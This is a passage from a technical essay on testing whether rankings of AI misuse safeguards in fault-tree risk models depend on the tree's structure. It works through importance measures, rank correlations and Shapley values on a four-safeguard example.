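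That last result supports Jackson and colleagues' hope that models may produce similar priorities even when their estimates of the size of a risk differ. But those teams ranked accident scenarios, and two teams could agree on that ranking and still disagree about which safeguards matter most.

To separate the two sources of disagreement, an organiser can have teams use the same tree with their own data, or the same data with their own trees. In the four-safeguard example, the three trees from the previous section (the original, the one where monitoring needs a flag, and the one with approved accounts) use the same probabilities for the four safeguards. Their top-event probabilities range from 0.010 to 0.034, a factor of 3.4. If two teams share the original tree but the second halves every failure probability used by the first, the second team's top-event probability is 0.0027, and the first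 team's is 3.6 times as high.

The two disagreements are about the same size but affect the ranking differently. Halving every probability moves weight theft from last to first on FV, with 0.73 against 0.27, because the online route needs three failures at once and becomes one-eighth as likely, while theft becomes half as likely. Redrawing the tree mainly changes the rank of account monitoring. The spread in a benchmark exercise's totals is therefore a poor guide to how much the teams' rankings would differ. An exercise for AI safeguards would need to record each team's ranking as well as its total.

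### The falsified estimates

The closest thing to such an experiment in AI risk modelling is a small test by Murray and colleagues. They sent a cybersecurity reviewer 12 probabilities, three of them falsified, and he objected to all three. They concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks.

If he had picked three of the twelve at random, he would have had a 1 in 220 chance of picking exactly the falsified ones, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But three catches are too few to estimate well how often he would catch such errors. A reviewer who spots only 37 per cent of false estimates would still catch all three about one time in twenty. His reaction to the nine genuine estimates also matters, because a reviewer who disputed everything would have caught all three false ones too.

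The test covered the baseline probabilities, which describe attacks without AI. Reviewers can compare these with incident reports and past attack rates. Estimates of how much AI helps an attacker are harder to check this way because there are few records to compare them with.

The test also covered only the numbers, not the structure. The reviewer saw a finished list of steps and judged whether the figure for each was right. Experts did review the scenarios as a whole, but nobody secretly removed a step or a route to see whether they would notice. The mechanics in the car study faced roughly that test, and they only partly compensated for what was missing. The modellers could easily test structure by deleting one route from a scenario, or showing one step as two, and giving the altered version to half of the reviewers.

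Murray and colleagues want firmer evidence than expert agreement, because two methods that agree can both be wrong. They hope to register predictions in advance for uplift studies and to compare their models with data from firms that track cyberattacks. One of their models covers attacks in which criminals both encrypt files and threaten to publish them. It predicts that the number of these attacks per actor will rise substantially once AI systems have mastered a benchmark called BountyBench. They expect the rise to be large enough for those firms to see, but add that it would be hard to attribute to AI, because AI capabilities and attack trends are changing at the same time. Such a comparison could show that a total is wrong. It would be weaker evidence about the tree, since several trees can predict the same rise and rank the safeguards differently.

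## Checks that reveal whether a ranking depends on the tree

In a structural sensitivity check, analysts change the tree instead of the input probabilities and record how the ranking changes. Nuclear analysts already do something similar. When part of a plant could reasonably be modelled in more than one way, Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to change the model's logic to match each credible alternative and recalculate the risk. They treat the choice as important if any alternative brings the risk up to the regulatory limit. A team ranking safeguards can instead check whether any alternative changes the order.

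Varying the probabilities alone would not show whether a ranking depends on the tree. Drouin and colleagues give a quick way to check whether uncertainty about a single event could push the risk over a limit. If a plant's core damage frequency is 3 in 100,000 per year and the limit is 5 in 100,000, an event with a RAW below 1.7 cannot push the frequency over the limit even if it is certain to happen. Suppose the developer in the four-safeguard example sets a limit of 0.025, which is 2.5 times the calculated risk. Refusal training has a RAW of 2.4, so no error in its failure probability could push the risk over that limit. But redrawing one gate so that monitoring needs a flag from the classifier gives a risk of 0.034, which exceeds it.

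A risk team could run six checks:

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regroup the parts | A rank that comes from dividing a safeguard | Wrong gates and missing pathways | Two recalculations per safeguard |
| Split and merge events | A rank that depends on the level of detail | Experts giving a different total when the question is split | A few recalculations per event |
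| Alter the gates | False independence, and reliance on another safeguard's signal | Dependence that has no single cause | One tree per pair, and time with engineers who know the system |
| Add a pathway | Conclusions that need a complete tree | A top event that is defined too narrowly | One formula per conclusion, and a judgement about what is plausible |
| Use separate teams | Choices that one team never questioned | Blind spots that all the teams share | Weeks of expert time per team |
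| Report the range of ranks | A fragile ranking presented as firm | Anything outside the trees tested | Almost nothing once the other checks are done |

### Regroup the parts

Suppose the team's tree splits refusal training and weight theft into two steps each and the classifier into two evasions, as worked out earlier. The team scores each part, then each safeguard as a whole.

| Safeguard | FV of parts | FV of whole | RAW of parts | RAW of whole |
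|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.4, 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Output classifier | 0.36, 0.26 | 0.60 | 6.4, 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Account monitoring | not split | 0.60 | not split | 3.4 |
| Weight security | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 10.6, 4.6 | 100 |

The classifier's parts rank in the last two of seven places on FV, while the whole classifier ties for first. If the two columns disagree like this, the team should report the whole safeguard's score.

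The software used to calculate RAW can make this check misleading. To find a group's RAW, Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to set the probability of every event in the group to 1 and recalculate. They advise against setting the events to "true" in the tree's logic, because that can delete cut sets. But with the probabilities set to 1, a program that simply adds up the cut sets will count the classifier's failure twice, once for each evasion, and give a RAW of 12.2 instead of 6.4. An overestimate is harmless when an analyst is screening for possible problems, but it distorts a ranking.

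### Split and merge events

The team replaces each event, one at a time, with a pair that has the same combined probability. For an event with probability q, two equal alternatives under an OR gate each get 1 − √(1 − q), and two equal steps under an AND gate each get √q. The classifier's 0.1 becomes two alternatives of 0.051 or two steps of 0.316.

The table shows where the parts rank among the five events in each new tree. An equals sign marks a tie.

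| Event split | FV rank, whole | FV, two alternatives | FV, two steps | RAW rank, whole | RAW, two alternatives | RAW, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1= | 4= | 1= | 4 | 4= | 4= |
| Output classifier | 1= | 4= | 1= | 2 | 2= | 4= |
| Account monitoring | 1= | 4= | 1= | 3 | 3= | 4= |
| Weight theft | 4 | 4= | 4= | 1 | 1= | 1= |

Dividing any online safeguard into alternatives moves it below weight theft in the FV ranking. Dividing the classifier into steps moves it from second to joint last in the RAW ranking.

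Splitting an event into equal steps can make its ranking look more secure than it is. When weight theft is split into two equal steps, each scores 6.9 on RAW, ahead of the classifier's 6.4. Both steps stay ahead only if their probabilities are between about 0.058 and 0.069. With any more uneven split, such as the 0.04 and 0.1 used earlier, one step falls below the classifier. The team should therefore try uneven splits too.

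Merging events has the opposite effect and raises their RAW. If the team combines refusal training and the classifier into one event with a probability of 0.03, its RAW is 20.4, compared with 2.4 and 6.4 for the two separately. If it combines all three online safeguards, the RAW is 100, the same as for weight theft.

None of these splits should change the score of a whole safeguard. If one does, either the software has made an error or one of the parts also contributes to the top event through another path.

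### Alter the gates

A team with a large tree may have too many pairs of safeguards to test at once and need to choose where to start. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which such techniques might fail, to see how far the failures overlap. A team could draw up a similar grid for its safeguards and start with the pairs that share the most failure conditions.

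For each pair in the example, suppose a shared cause accounts for a tenth of the more reliable safeguard's failures, and both safeguards still fail as often as before. The table gives each safeguard's FV for failures that the shared cause did not produce.

| Shared cause added | Refusal training | Output classifier | Account monitoring | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
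| Refusals and classifier (0.01) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Refusals and monitoring (0.02) | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Classifier and monitoring (0.01) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Whichever online safeguard is outside the shared cause moves into first place alone. The three pairs that include weight theft change no ranks.

None of the six additions changes the RAW order, though parts of it hold only narrowly. Refusal training would overtake monitoring if a shared cause of classifier and monitoring failure had a probability of 0.014, about a seventh of the classifier's total failure probability. Monitoring would overtake the classifier if a jailbreak that defeats both the refusals and the classifier had a probability of 0.045, nearly half of that total.

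The team should also ask what each safeguard needs from the others before it can act. In the example, this question shows that monitoring may start only after the classifier raises a flag. If so, monitoring ranks last on both scores.

Drouin and colleagues warn that alternatives affecting the same part of a model can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, so analysts should test them together. In the example, making monitoring depend on the classifier's flag raises the top-event probability by 0.024, and adding the approved accounts raises it by 0.006, but making both changes raises it by 0.053. The classifier lets answers through on an approved account, so it raises no flag, and a malicious user with such an account meets no working safeguard.

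They acknowledge that changing a model's logic can take significant resources and allow a rough upper bound instead. If the events leading up to the disputed part of a sequence are rare enough, the risk stays under the limit however the dispute is settled.

### Add a pathway and find where a conclusion flips

A team can't list the pathways it hasn't thought of, but it can calculate how likely they would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose a pathway with probability u bypasses every safeguard. A safeguard's RAW becomes

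RAW′ = [Q(1) + u × (1 − Q(1))] / [Q + u × (1 − Q)]

Setting this equal to 2, one of the cut-offs used in reactor regulation, and solving gives

u = d / (1 + d), where d = Q(1) − 2Q

For refusal training, Q(1) is 0.02392 and Q is 0.009976, so d is 0.003968 and u is just under 0.004. The table lists this flip point and others for the example.

| Conclusion | Pathway added | Conclusion flips at |
|---|---|---|
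| Refusal training's RAW is above 2 | Bypasses every safeguard | 0.004 |
| Monitoring's RAW is above 2 | Bypasses every safeguard | 0.014 |
| The classifier's RAW is above 2 | Bypasses every safeguard | 0.042 |
| Weight security's FV is above 0.1 | Bypasses every safeguard | 0.030 |
| Monitoring has a higher RAW than refusal training | Only refusal training can block it | 0.014 |
| The classifier has a higher RAW than monitoring | Only monitoring can block it | 0.036 |
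| Weight security has a lower FV than the online safeguards | An employee copies the weights, which weight security should prevent | 0.002 |

Drouin and colleagues use the same reasoning for single events. They find the "transitional" probability at which the risk would reach the limit, then ask whether any realistic account of the event could produce it. If none could, the uncertainty about the event's probability doesn't matter to the decision.

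The classifier's RAW falls below 2 only if the missing pathways are about four times as likely as everything already in the tree. Weight security's last place on FV is much less certain, because a missing kind of theft half as likely as the one in the tree would put it first. Murray and colleagues set their leak terms to zero, and a calculation like this would show which of their conclusions depend on that choice.

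The hard part is deciding what value of u is plausible. The mechanics in the car study gave too little weight to causes missing from their diagram, so a team should hesitate to dismiss a flip point as too high.

### Compare trees drawn by separate teams

The checks so far test only changes that someone thought of making. A second team may draw the system in a way the first team never considered. If the teams use the same failure probabilities for the safeguards, any difference in their rankings must come from the trees.

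Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), measures how well two orders agree. It takes every pair of safeguards and counts the pair as concordant if both teams put the same one higher, and as discordant if they disagree:

τ = (concordant − discordant) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

N is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs each team ranks as tied. A τ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

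Suppose one team draws the original tree and another draws the tree in which monitoring needs a flag. Ranked by RAW, the first team's order is weight security, classifier, monitoring, refusal training, and the second team's order swaps the last two. Five of the six pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

By FV, the original tree ties the three online safeguards, which makes three tied pairs, and the other tree ties only refusal training and the classifier. Both trees rank refusal training and the classifier above weight security, but they rank monitoring and weight security in opposite orders. With two concordant pairs and one discordant pair, τ is 1/√(3 × 5), or 0.26. A third team that includes the approved accounts adds two more comparisons.

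| Trees compared | τ on FV | τ on RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Original and "monitoring needs a flag" | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Original and "approved accounts" | 0.77 | 1 |
| "Monitoring needs a flag" and "approved accounts" | −0.20 | 0.67 |

The teams mostly agree about which protections must not lapse, but not about which improvements would remove the most risk.

With only four safeguards, a high τ is weak evidence. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders have a τ of at least 0.67 with any given order, so two teams ranking at random would reach that level one time in six. τ also weights a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as a swap at the top, which matters to a developer who can make only one improvement.

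This check takes the most work. Murray and colleagues report that building a single risk model can take experts with a rare combination of skills up to a month of part-time work. Much of that time goes into estimating probabilities, so teams that only draw trees would need less. Outsiders could also take part without seeing sensitive figures. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to share than its parameter values, which may be more sensitive.

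Kendall's W, a related statistic, measures agreement among more than two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Murray and colleagues use it to check whether experts and a language model agree on how hard benchmark tasks are. For the three RAW rankings here, W is 0.91.

An overall figure like this can hide large changes in individual ranks. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) ranked variables by scores based on Shapley values in 100 models of credit card default. Kendall's W was 0.98, and the variables near the top and bottom kept their ranks, but those in the middle changed rank from one model to the next.

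### Report each safeguard's best and worst rank

The team therefore needs to show the ranks themselves. The table covers fourteen trees:

- the original
- the six with a shared cause
- the one where monitoring needs a flag, with and without approved accounts
- one with a pathway that bypasses everything
- three with a pathway of probability 0.03 that only refusal training, only the classifier or only monitoring can block
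- one where an employee copies the weights, with a probability of 0.01

Each score is for a whole safeguard, so splitting or merging events doesn't widen the range. Where a tree includes a shared cause, the FV scores again exclude it.

| Safeguard | FV rank, original | Best | Worst | RAW rank, original | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1= | 1 | 2= | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Output classifier | 1= | 1 | 2= | 2 | 2 | 2 |
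| Account monitoring | 1= | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Weight security | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The developer can be fairly confident that losing weight security or the classifier would increase risk more than losing any other protection. It can't tell whether improving monitoring would remove the most risk or the least, and the same is true of weight security. Weight security's range is wide because of one tree, which includes an employee who copies the weights, so finding out how many employees could do that would narrow the range considerably.

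The ranges reflect only the trees in the set. The classifier ranks second on RAW in all fourteen, but it would drop to third if the pathway that only monitoring can block had a probability above 0.036.

*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) reports ranges of this kind for a different problem, scoring how much each training example contributes to a machine learning model. It compares each example's best and worst rank under different measures of the model's performance. Some examples' ranks hardly changed, but the typical example's rank could change significantly. For between 2 and 5 per cent of examples, the choice of measure determined whether a rule that discards the bottom 10 per cent would keep them.

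Someone who can choose the measure can influence the result. A risk team could likewise influence its ranking by choosing tree variants after seeing the scores, so it should choose them beforehand.

### Shapley value stability analysis

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues briefly describe another check, Shapley value stability analysis, for models that nobody can compare with real outcomes. They say that if the variables keep the same order of importance across different rounds of expert estimates, the model's structure is at least internally coherent, but that this does not guarantee that the model represents real risk.

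A Shapley value is an average over orders. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on forecasting for banks, explains the calculation. An analyst switches the inputs from old to new one at a time and records how much each switch changes the result. The size of each change depends on which inputs have already been switched, so the analyst repeats this for every possible order and averages. For n inputs, the value of input i is

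φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)]

where the sum runs over all orders and v is the change produced by a set of inputs. The values always add up to the total change.

In the four-safeguard example, v can be the risk removed by perfecting a set of safeguards. Perfecting refusal training removes about 0.006 if neither the classifier nor monitoring is perfect yet, and nothing otherwise. Refusal training comes before both in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is about 0.002, or 20 per cent of the risk. Weight security's share is 40 per cent. FV ranks weight security last because it counts the whole online route's risk for each of the three online safeguards, whereas the Shapley value divides that risk among them.

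To run the stability analysis, the team repeats the calculation with other experts' estimates. The last row of the table changes the tree instead.

| Tree and estimates | Refusal training | Output classifier | Account monitoring | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree, original estimates | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Original tree, all estimates halved | 9% | 9% | 9% | 73% |
| Original tree, online estimates of 0.4, 0.15 and 0.15 | 23% | 23% | 23% | 31% |
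| Monitoring needs a flag, original estimates | 44% | 44% | 0% | 12% |

The order is the same for all three sets of estimates, so the original tree passes this check. But changing one gate moves weight security from first to third. The three online safeguards share an AND gate, so they would tie for any set of estimates, and their stability is no evidence that the gate is right.

Shapley values also change when an analyst splits an event. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) studied voters who divide their votes between two identities. If three voters must all agree, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If one of them becomes two voters and all four must agree, each has 1/4, so the pair has 1/2. Splitting refusal training into two steps similarly raises its share of the risk from 20 to 30 per cent. Splitting can also lower a Shapley value,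 and in another of their examples it cuts the voter's value from 1/3 to 1/6. They prove that splitting in two can at most double a voter's Shapley value but can shrink it by a much larger factor when there are many voters.

*groupShapley* (2021) shows that the parts' values add up to the group's value if the groups are independent of one another and the result is a sum of separate contributions from each group. An AND gate multiplies probabilities, so it fails the second condition. The shares in the chain of attack steps met it only because they were calculated from logarithms.

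For the analysis to test the tree's structure, a team would have to change the tree as well as the estimates. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) did something similar in a study of which personal characteristics predict income, using a diagram that specifies which variables must come before others. Adding or deleting a single link often left the scores nearly unchanged, with correlations above 0.97, but removing certain links shifted them much more. This suggests changing one gate at a time to find the few that most affect the ranking.

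### What published AI risk models have tested

Checks on published AI risk models appear to vary the inputs but not the structure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes varying the probabilities of a Bayesian network's root nodes, the ones with no causes above them, to see which affect the result most. It also proposes setting nodes to hypothetical states to explore "what-if" scenarios. Neither method changes the links between nodes. In their methodology, Murray and colleagues describe a sensitivity analysis to find the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of risk.

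The companion study by Barrett and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compares results across its nine cyber models, which cover different attacks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the results would change if two teams modelled the same attack differently.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, comes closer to the idea. It separates assumptions that are essential to a pathway from those that affect only its likelihood or severity. It recommends comparing the pathways behind two assessments before comparing their final probabilities, but does not run such a comparison itself. It also says that its framework does not provide calibrated sensitivities or rank the assumptions that dominate the risk.

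Jackson and colleagues list creating quality measures for AI risk models as a research priority. They also propose recording the assumption and evidence behind each parameter, and updating the model after substantive changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. A team could keep the same record for its gates and pathways. In the four-safeguard example, one entry would be that monitoring can act without a flag from the classifier. The team would rerun the checks if the developer changed how alerts reach the people who review accounts.
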